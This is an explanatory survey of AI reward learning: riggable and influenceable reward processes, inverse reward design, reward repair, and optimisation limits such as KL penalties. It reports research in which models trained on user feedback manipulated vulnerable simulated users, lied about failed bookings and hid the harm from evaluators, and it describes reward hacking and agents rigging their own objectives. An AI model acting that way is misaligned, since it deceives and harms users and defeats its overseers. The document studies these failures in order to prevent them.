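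| Each parent independently gives either answer with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the agent expects 10 points from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father. It asks the mother and learns nothing, since it already knew what she would say. If the parents answer independently, the agent's choice of parent may still decide its career, but it cannot tell in advance which choice would earn more points.

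Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a point if its side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it gets the point if its side loses. With or without the swap, a white win and a black win are equally likely to be the rewarded outcome, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

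Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps with more possible environments, that has the same expected rewards and therefore the same best behaviour. This is only partly reassuring, because the matching process may use strange rewards. For example, one process that matches the case of independent parents uses one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents would say "banker".

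### Worse under every reward

A riggable process can also make an agent waste reward. Suppose that asking the mother costs one point, whichever career turns out to be right:

| Action | Score under the banker reward | Score under the doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions. But an agent that knows what each parent will say asks the mother, because it would get 9 points as a banker and only 1 point as a doctor.

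Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. They prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never does it. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would make the best policy do it. Whether a riggable agent wastes reward in this way therefore depends on the particular reward functions.

### What people would have said

The proposed remedy is to make the objective depend on what would have happened without the agent's interference. Suppose the designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone writes and puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write that function itself. If the designer instead specifies the function that someone *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, writing its own does not change the agent's objective. In general, the designer picks a default policy, and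 the correct reward function is the one that the learning process would have produced under that policy.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid. Money lay to the north of the agent and a stethoscope to the south, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move lost the agent 0.1 points. An agent that asked neither parent was scored on the average of the two rewards. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct reward was whatever she would say.

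| Agent's belief | What the ordinary agent did | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score on the correct reward | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asked the father and obeyed him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
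| Parents agree | Asked the father and obeyed him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row is the most worrying. The ordinary agent knew that either parent would say "doctor", but avoided asking because leaving the question unresolved was worth more to it than getting the answer. In the first row, it made a pointless trip to hear an answer it already knew.

The comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the researchers defined the correct reward as the one that agent was pursuing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well the remedy would work elsewhere.

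To use the remedy, an agent needs an accurate model of what people would have said under the default policy. On the grid, the researchers gave it the right probabilities. Someone also has to define terms such as "asking" and "parent" precisely. The greatest difficulty for iterative reward design is that it consists of people modifying the learning process while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify in this way will almost certainly be riggable.

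The remedy also conflicts with one of the main reasons for trial and error. If people work out some of their preferences by seeing what a system does, as Shankar's practitioners did, then the answers they would have given with the system switched off can't reflect what they would have learned from it. A default policy that showed people a fixed set of outputs might teach them some of the same things, but the designer would have to choose the outputs in advance.

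### Which version of the person counts?

The parents in the example have settled answers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers people whose preferences change, partly because of the system. The paper's model adds a *cognitive state*, meaning everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, and the same event can receive different rewards in different states.

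In the main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. The first time scores −100 because he hates it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later time scores 100. If doing nothing scores 0, the system breaks even after two steps and is ahead after three. A system that maximises the total score, with each step scored by Bob's views at the time, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best for both the original Bob, who would never want to see this material, and the converted Bob, who would always want to.

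The numbers alone may not be enough to decide whose preferences should count. Readers may side with the original Bob, but the same numbers could describe a child who hates violin practice at first and later loves to play, and most people would then side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues make this point more generally, noting that changing the story can make the same influence seem desirable.

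They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any objections from before the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Cannot aim to improve on that course |
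| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May allow nothing except inaction |

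ParetoUD requires a policy to be at least as good as the system doing nothing, as judged by every possible version of the person. From the policies that pass, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

A system that uses the initial reward gains nothing by changing a person to win their approval. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. Retraining the reward model may not help, since Bob would give the same answers again. Using the initial reward can also change people for the worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even if he becomes miserable.

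Carroll and colleagues think that standard RLHF is closest to the final reward, because labellers judge a response after reading it, so a response that wins them over by flattery or by hiding information gets full credit. The researchers built their examples to show that each objective can fail, so the examples do not show how often it would. They also assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences change, which no real developer knows.

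### Training on users' approval

The GPT-4o episode suggested that training on users' ratings can encourage flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already found much worse behaviour in simulations. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model with safety training, and repeated three steps:

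1. The model talks to simulated users.
2. Another language model predicts how each user would rate the conversation.
3. Training makes replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and those from the worst-rated ones less likely.

The simulated users gave what the researchers call *gameable* feedback, meaning that harmful replies could earn their approval. The model learned different tricks in each setting:

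- As a therapist, it encouraged users who were tempted by drugs, theft or violence.
- As a booking assistant with a faulty tool, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of their trips.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, it left out the risks.
- On politics, it agreed with even the most extreme views.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users give sensible feedback. When only 2 per cent were vulnerable, the model still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It used background details in the prompt to tell the two groups apart. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

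Adding standard safety examples, even as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model trained without these examples scored about the same as the original on those tests.

Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, though no version of this filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the problematic material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

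In these experiments, the model exploited weaknesses that users already had and did not change what they wanted. Williams and colleagues therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to users. The experiments also involved no real users, and the researchers argue only that a minority of people plausibly give feedback like this.

A follow-up suggests the outcome depends heavily on the setting and the training method. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the same settings, with half the users vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm), but more when giving advice (0.81) or discussing politics (0.72).

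To find out why, the team made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Telling the model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. The pattern came close to the therapy setting's only after the team also described vulnerable users as vulnerable and had them write like the other users. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for validation.

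Eshuijs and colleagues also found that safety training can protect a model. In the therapy setting, two models without it became about as harmful as the smallest safety-trained models, while safety-trained models the same size as those two did little or no harm. The training method may have preserved this protection. It compared five replies to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforced what the model already tended to write. Williams's method picked the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, which gives a rare harmful reply more chance to enter the training data. Models could also earn approval without doing harm, since asking the user questions raised the reward in the therapy and advice settings. One weakness is that the simulated ratings agreed poorly with those of a second language model.

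*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that might distort a user's beliefs, or lead to judgements or actions at odds with the user's own values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. On invented prompts, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes scored riskier replies higher than safer ones.

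This suggests that real ratings can reward the wrong behaviour, but not that training on them caused that behaviour. A rating also doesn't show what the user will think later. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a possible loop in which agreeable replies encourage users to share more about themselves, and a system then uses those details to manipulate them. The paper acknowledges that existing studies do not establish the whole loop.

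### Is training too short-sighted to steer anyone?

One reply to these worries is that ordinary training does not reward a model for planning that far ahead. In a typical round of RLHF, the reward model is fixed and scores one response at a time, so changing what people will want next month would not raise the policy's score in that round.

This is a good reason to doubt that current training produces long-term strategies for changing people's preferences, and none of these experiments found one. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of only one or two exchanges. They tried up to ten exchanges, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

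However, a short horizon does not prevent steering that is rewarded quickly. All the harmful behaviour that Williams and colleagues found took only one or two exchanges. A short horizon can even encourage some kinds of influence. In another of Carroll's examples, clickbait increases engagement now but later reduces users' trust in the recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it.

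Selection can also produce far-sighted behaviour in systems trained to be short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with a game in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by one point. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate, and agents trained on their own with a standard method almost never did.

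The researchers then trained many of these agents in parallel, and at regular intervals replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, cooperation often spread. Agents that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were copied. Cooperation spread even when the researchers selected after every move, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move. The Q-learning algorithm cooperated persistently in three of five runs without any selection, apparently because of the same correlation between successive moves.

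In a simulated news service, selecting among 20 recommenders by how well they predicted clicks made users' interests change faster and further. Recommendations always affected users in the simulation by design, but selection strengthened the effect.

Companies select in a similar way when they choose between versions of a product by users' reactions. Han and colleagues propose using their prediction of heart emojis, along with checks on safety and helpfulness, to decide which models Meta releases. Across ten earlier versions, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. Meta also judged its companion characters by user engagement in week-long trials. A version that made people more dependent on it could do well in such a trial and be released, even if its training never rewarded dependence. Neither study tested whether this happened.

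Krueger and colleagues suggest a partial remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another agent inherits the effects of its actions. In the game, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where it remained as high as 20 per cent. It did not work well in the news simulation. A company could try something similar by moving users between versions during a trial, so that if one version made users easier to please, the other versions would benefit too. But a version that taught users something useful would also lose some of the credit for it.

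## How can a designed reward be treated as evidence about the true objective?

A designer who tests a reward and keeps it gives some evidence of what they want, even if the reward is wrong in places. But this evidence covers only the situations they tested. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes that a robot treat its written reward as an observation about the true objective, not as its definition.

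In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass. Once deployed, the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. If it takes her reward literally, it may drive straight into the lava. A reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour on every map she tested, so Alice could not have noticed that the penalty was missing. Its absence is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

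*Inverse reward design* means inferring the true objective from the written reward and the situations the designer had in mind. It needs a model of how designers choose rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour in those situations:

P(written reward | true reward, training situations) = exp(β × V) / Z

V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training situations. β measures how reliable the designer is. When β is zero, the designer chooses a reward at random, and when it is high, they almost always choose one of the best available. Z is the sum of exp(β × V) over every reward the designer could have written, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

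Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

P(true reward | written reward, training situations) ∝ P(true reward) × exp(β × V) / Z

P(true reward) is the *prior*, the robot's belief before it sees the written reward, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Some candidates give a high value to any behaviour. Dividing by Z corrects for this, so a candidate gains support only if the written reward scores well under that candidate compared with the alternatives.

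### A map with lava

Suppose that each step costs a point and that Alice's test map has two routes to the target, one with six steps on dirt and one with four steps, two of them on grass. The robot doesn't know whether a grass cell is worth 0 or −2 to Alice, or whether a lava cell is worth −10, 0 or +10. It starts with all six combinations equally likely. Alice can either penalise grass, which sends the robot along the dirt, or ignore grass, which sends it across. She penalises grass and leaves lava at 0. With β = 1, the robot reasons as follows:

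- If Alice minds grass, the dirt route is worth −6 to her and the grass route −8. She would then write the penalty with a probability of e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 0.88.
- If she doesn't mind grass, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is only about 0.12.

The robot is now 88 per cent sure that Alice minds grass. Neither route crosses lava, so lava doesn't enter either calculation, and its three possible values remain equally likely. They would be equally likely whatever number Alice had written for lava.

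After deployment, the robot has to choose between a direct route of three steps, one of them on lava, and a detour of seven steps on dirt:

| True value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −13 | −7 |
| 0 | −3 | −7 |
| +10 | 7 | −7 |
| Average | −3 | −7 |
| Worst case | −13 | −7 |

A robot that takes the designed reward literally drives through the lava. So does a robot that maximises expected reward. Averaging over the candidate reward functions is the same as planning with their average, so the robot's uncertainty doesn't affect its route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour around the lava.

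This rule depends on the reference point, the outcome whose reward is set to zero. In the example, dirt is the reference point, so only lava's reward is uncertain. If lava were the reference point, only dirt's reward would be uncertain, and the cautious robot would prefer the lava. The researchers tried three kinds of reference point, and the average of what the robot encountered in training worked best. They suspect this is because their test maps resembled the training maps.

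### What the robot did in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on randomly generated maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps added 5 per cent lava. They counted how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had an arbitrary reward for it. In another, it had two sensors whose readings matched on all the terrain in training but differed on lava, which one registered as grass and the other as the target. This imitates reward hacking, since a robot that took its designed reward literally might head for the lava as if it were the target. With inverse reward design, the robot could not tell which sensor mattered, so it went to the target that both sensors recognised. It reliably avoided the lava in both versions.

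In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each cell. Inverse reward design still helped when the reward was a simple formula applied to those numbers. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the reward was calculated.

Computing Z exactly would mean planning the robot's behaviour under every reward Alice might have written. One shortcut is to work out what the robot would do on the training maps under the written reward, and treat that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times. Standard inverse reinforcement learning can then infer the true reward from these demonstrations. As this shortcut shows, the numbers in the written reward matter to the method only through the behaviour they produce in training.

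The method therefore requires a record of which situations the designer had in mind, and few designers keep one. It also makes the robot very cautious. In the example, a pot of gold that Alice never considered would have the same three possible values as lava, so the robot would avoid it too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will have to ask the designer about such cases.

### Asking about second-best behaviour

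Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, work out which questions to ask. In their example, Alice is building an assistant that buys flights. She wants cheap tickets, but would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight on offer, a $7 nonstop. Because the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight, she forgets to penalise them, and it buys one next time.

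Ordinary inverse reward design would leave the assistant unsure about overnight flights, because it learns only that the $7 flight was best. The active version asks Alice to choose between two rewards, neither of which would lead the assistant to buy that flight. With one, it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the assistant learns that she would pay extra to avoid flying overnight. Choosing from a short list makes a designer compare behaviours that are worse than the best one, while her choice from every possible reward would reveal only the best.

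To choose a question, the system calculates how much it expects to learn from the answer:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known

Suppose two candidates for the true reward are equally likely. If each would lead Alice to a different answer, her answer gives one bit of information about which is true. If she would be torn between the options under either reward, her answer is just as hard to predict but gives no information about the reward. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from her indecision.

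Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers on choices among 100 flights and on a navigation task. The system usually started with a million candidate rewards, asked 20 questions, and was then tested on how well it acted in 100 new environments. Carefully chosen questions beat random questions and ordinary inverse reward design. Questions with many options taught the system more at first, but in one test even random questions with few options overtook ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. A second type of question, in which the designer chooses the weights of one or a few features and the system sets the rest, also worked well.

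These tests favoured the method, because the simulated designers made mistakes at exactly the rate the system assumed. The method also cannot learn about anything missing from the training environment. On a map without lava, two rewards that differ only in their value for lava produce the same behaviour, so Alice has no basis for choosing between them.

### Proposing the next test

That problem requires a different environment. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), He and Dragan have the system propose one, in a loop much like iterative reward design:

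1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current test situations.
2. The system infers which true rewards are still plausible.
3. It samples many new situations and proposes the one from which it expects to learn the most.
4. The designer watches what the current reward leads to there and revises it.

The system learns most from situations where plausible reward functions favour different actions. The current reward tends to fail in these situations, although nobody programmed the system to look for failures.

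He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, the situations the method proposed led to better driving on unseen roads than situations chosen at random or by difficulty, measured by how close the obstacles were. Difficulty was a poor guide to where the reward would fail. In one case, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles.

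The researchers then recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds with each method. The rewards designed with the system's proposals led to the fewest violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Some of the proposals that the experts said best exposed bad driving broke none of these rules. In several of them, the car narrowly avoided a crash. A search for rule violations, which is common in industry, would have missed those cases.

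Such a system might have helped Booth and colleagues' experts by proposing a layout with a long walk between food and water. But it can propose only layouts its simulator can generate. If the simulator doesn't include lava, the robot will still encounter it for the first time after deployment.

### Correcting only what is wrong

Inverse reward design distrusts a written reward wherever the designer did not test it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from the opposite presumption. They keep the written reward and correct it only where people's judgements contradict it. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, also requires a *reference policy*, such as one trained on a few human demonstrations. It works in rounds:

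1. The system trains a policy on the written reward plus a correction, which starts at zero.
2. It records several runs of this policy and the same number of runs of the reference policy.
3. A person compares each run of one with each run of the other and says which is better.
4. A neural network learns a new correction from all the comparisons so far, and the next round begins.

In step 4, the correction is a number for each *transition*, meaning a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. The network learns it by minimising

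preference error + λ₁ × (size of correction where the written reward ranked the runs correctly) + λ₂ × (size of correction on the better run where it ranked them wrongly)

The first term is the usual one from the Bradley–Terry model. The second keeps the written reward unchanged where it already agrees with the person. The third penalises changes to the reward of the run the person prefers. Suppose the written reward gives 10 points to a run in which self-driving cars block a motorway entrance, and 6 points to ordinary driving, but the person prefers ordinary driving. The network could correct the ranking by raising the 6 or lowering the 10, and because of the third term it mostly lowers the 10.

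Without the last two terms, the network learned to give too much reward to the reference policy's mediocre actions. These terms suit rewards that are too high for bad behaviour, as in most known cases of reward hacking. If a reward is wrong in some other way, both terms weaken as comparisons accumulate.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks, including the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations that Laidlaw and colleagues had used:

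| Task | What the written reward gets wrong | What the policy learns | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even when infections are low | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Counts average speed, not commuting time | Blocks the entrance to keep the motorway fast | 361 |
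| Watering tomatoes | Pays for a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

After two corrections, the repaired rewards led to much better policies than any rival method on three of the tasks. In the traffic task, they only matched the standard approach of learning a reward from scratch. When the researchers repeated the main comparison of methods with nine random seeds, no rival did significantly better at any point after the first round of comparisons.

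The tomato task shows why learning a reward from scratch is harder. After 1,800 comparisons, many of which favoured runs that visited more tomatoes, that method had learned to reward every step onto a tomato. Its policy stayed with one tomato forever, although each tomato counts only once. The written reward was flawed, but it already contained information that the comparisons had not provided.

Each round of the pandemic task uses 6,241 comparisons, but these involve only 158 different runs, 79 from each policy. Someone who could score each run consistently would not have to make every comparison separately. The researchers simulated all the judgements because collecting so many from experts would have been too expensive. In the tomato task, slightly noisier judgements did no harm, but doubling the noise made the results worse. At that level, a pair that people would have judged correctly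 90 per cent of the time was judged correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good. A randomly initialised one worked about as well in most cases, apparently because it only had to provide a contrast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, if the judgements contain no errors and some other conditions hold, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing, though this guarantees little when the reference policy is random.

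The written reward matters more. The method failed to repair a random neural network used in its place. In the insulin task, a repaired reward also stopped working well when a new policy trained on it for much longer than during the repair. Because the method relies on the written reward until someone objects, a robot in Lavaland would have to drive into the lava before it received a correction, which is acceptable only in a simulator.

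### Putting a learned reward into words

A reward model's preferences are harder to inspect than a written reward formula because they are encoded in the model's parameters. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that describes these preferences as a short list of weighted objectives in plain language.

Obj-Disco uses copies of a language model saved at several points while it trained on the reward. Another language model reads how the answers to the same prompts changed over training and suggests what the reward might be favouring. Obj-Disco keeps the suggestion that best explains the scores, then finds prompts where the objectives kept so far predict the scores badly and uses those prompts to generate more suggestions. Several language-model judges must score each new objective consistently from its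 description, and the objective must follow a regular trend over training.

Chen and colleagues applied this to a public reward model designed to favour helpful answers. In one trial, the list included clearer and more specific advice (weight 0.35), longer answers (0.27) and greater permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts (0.08). A designer who wanted only helpfulness could recognise the last item as a mistake without having known to look for it.

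The method found a misaligned objective of this kind in 20 of 34 trials. Checking against a fixed list of 15 objectives found one in 15 trials, and asking a language model to explain a random sample of answers never found one. A single run of the method is therefore a poor safety check, since it would miss the problem about 41 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested the descriptions by training new policies on them, and these policies reached more than 90 per cent of the original policy's score on the original reward. This percentage is hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so adding the same number to all of them would change it.

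The studies with people are easier to interpret, but their results are weaker. In one, people chose which of four policies behaved most like the original. They picked the one trained on Obj-Disco's description 36 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the best rival and 21 per cent for the untrained model. In another, people saw example answers chosen by Obj-Disco and had to pick out the objective from four options. They were right 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The descriptions are informative, but a designer should not assume that they are complete.

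### If the model of the person is wrong

Inverse reward design infers what Alice wants from an assumption about how she makes mistakes. If that assumption is wrong, the inference may be wrong. The formula treats mistakes as random and assumes that larger ones are rarer, but people also make systematic mistakes. For example, most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study scored each state on its own.

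Most research on this problem studies demonstrations, but a similar concern applies to written rewards, since both methods infer a goal from an imperfect choice. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They then inferred each person's reward using the common assumption that people are rational apart from random noise. The result could be worse than simply keeping the prior.

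Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that even a tiny error in a system's model of a person can make the inferred reward badly wrong. For tasks with continuous actions and any set of observations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose true reward is very far from the one the system infers. If no model of a person can be perfect, this seems to undermine reward inference as a whole.

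Hong and colleagues' reply is that such a person would be very strange. The proof places all the deviations at exactly the actions that the system happened to observe. They also prove a more hopeful result:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × D

D is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the reward changes. Halving D halves the upper bound on the squared error in the reward.

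This result holds only if the person's behaviour and the model both respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, once an action has started to become less likely as a reward rises, it must not become more likely again as the reward rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues show that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition. A small error in the reward can also have large effects in some environments.

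They then tested the relationship on data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The system had to infer where the players were trying to land. As the researchers made its model of the players more realistic, its estimate improved steadily, with no sign of the disaster described in the first theorem. This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and most real objectives are much more complicated.

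Chan and colleagues add that the model may not need to be very accurate. In many of their simulations, a system given the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed random noise. Biases can even make behaviour more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned far ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. Short-sighted drivers overtook by leaving the road if they cared enough about speed, so watching short-sighted drivers reduced the uncertainty by about as much as narrowing four possibilities to two. The system benefits only if it models the drivers as short-sighted.

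### If the true objective is not on the list

An accurate model of the designer does not help if the true reward is not among the candidates. In the terrain example, suppose the robot considers only 0 and +10 as values for lava. Its worst case for the direct route is now −3, so even the cautious robot drives through the lava.

In their experiments, Mindermann and colleagues gave simulated designers true rewards that depended on combinations of features, but had the system assume that each feature counted separately. After asking its questions, the system was confident about the true reward but still made bad choices in new environments. Mistaken confidence is worse than uncertainty here, because the methods in this section use uncertainty to decide when to be careful and what to ask.

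One reply is to consider a wider range of candidate rewards. When Mindermann and colleagues included rewards with combinations of features, the system learned them well, even though its questions still involved only simple rewards. Designers can also add features later with He and Dragan's method, which recalculates what each of the designer's earlier rewards implied. Preference-Based Reward Repair avoids an explicit list, since its neural network can learn many different corrections.

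All of these remedies still require someone to notice that something is missing. A system that chooses tests by expected information gain will not test cases where all its candidate reward functions agree, even if they are all wrong. Designers would therefore benefit from including some tests that the system did not choose.

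## How strongly should a provisional objective be optimised?

A designer who optimises an imperfect proxy too little wastes the information in it, but optimising too far exploits its errors. The content recommender in the four-attribute example did best at a proxy score of 10, out of a maximum of 14.1, but the designer could not identify that point from the proxy alone. Several methods limit optimisation without locating the best stopping point directly, and each depends on an assumption about where the proxy is wrong.

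Even a very poor proxy can justify a little optimisation. In their Theorem 3, Marklund and colleagues consider a designer who can send the agent only a few bits about what they want. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies, and then shifts towards those that score well on the proxy. It maximises

λ × expected proxy reward − KL divergence from the random choice

where λ is the *optimisation pressure*. At zero, the agent ignores the proxy. As λ grows, it comes to choose whichever of these policies scores highest. The theorem states that, however few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero with which the agent does better on average than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise there would be nothing to choose between.

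The proof uses a proxy that equals η times the true reward plus random noise. Making the number η small reduces the information as far as necessary. As λ rises from zero, the average true value at first rises at a rate of

η × variance of true value among the starting policies

which is positive. The noise cancels out on average because it has nothing to do with the true reward.

This proves only that a good setting exists. The proof covers only the very start of the curve, so it does not give the λ at which the curve peaks, and a proxy with few bits will probably gain little before the peak. It also uses a proxy built for the purpose, with purely random errors, rather than one that leaves out the well-being of a community. But the same calculation shows that the first small step helps on average for any proxy that is positively correlated with the true reward among the starting policies.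 That correlation is close to the condition in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a good proxy.

### A price on moving away

The usual way to limit optimisation in RLHF is the KL penalty, which has the same form as Marklund's objective, with β = 1/λ. The policy that maximises the penalised score is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(score / β)

Suppose an assistant writes three kinds of plan. Ordinary plans score 0 on the proxy and are truly worth 0. Good plans score 1 and are worth 1. A few plans exploit the proxy, scoring 2 although they are worth −1. The formula then gives:

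| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76.3% | 23.1% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 53.1% | 43.7% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 30.5% | 59.2% | 10.3% | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 9.6% | 58.5% | 31.9% | 1.22 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 2.4% | 39.3% | 58.3% | 1.56 | −0.19 |

The proxy looks excellent before training, when its correlation with true value is 0.95. The best β is about 0.35, and at 0.2 the policy is already worse than it was before training. The proxy score keeps rising down the table, so the designer cannot use it to decide where to stop.

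Real experiments show the same trade-off. Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a single reward model, with a quarter of the preference labels reversed. A β of 0.2 prevented over-optimisation but noticeably reduced the quality the policy reached.

A KL penalty helps most when the proxy's errors are on outputs that the base policy rarely produces. It did little against the loopholes that Liu and colleagues studied, probably because the base policy could already write plans that used them. If exploits made up 10 per cent of the plans in the table before training, the policy would hardly have to change to favour them.

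### Errors that are rare but enormous

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail even when exploits are extremely rare, if the proxy's errors are *heavy-tailed*. Errors are heavy-tailed when very large ones are much more common than they would be if their probability fell off exponentially.

For example, suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a response by more than t points is 1/t². A policy can raise its average score by at least 10 points if it makes such responses happen with probability 10/t:

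| Overrated by more than | Base probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats |

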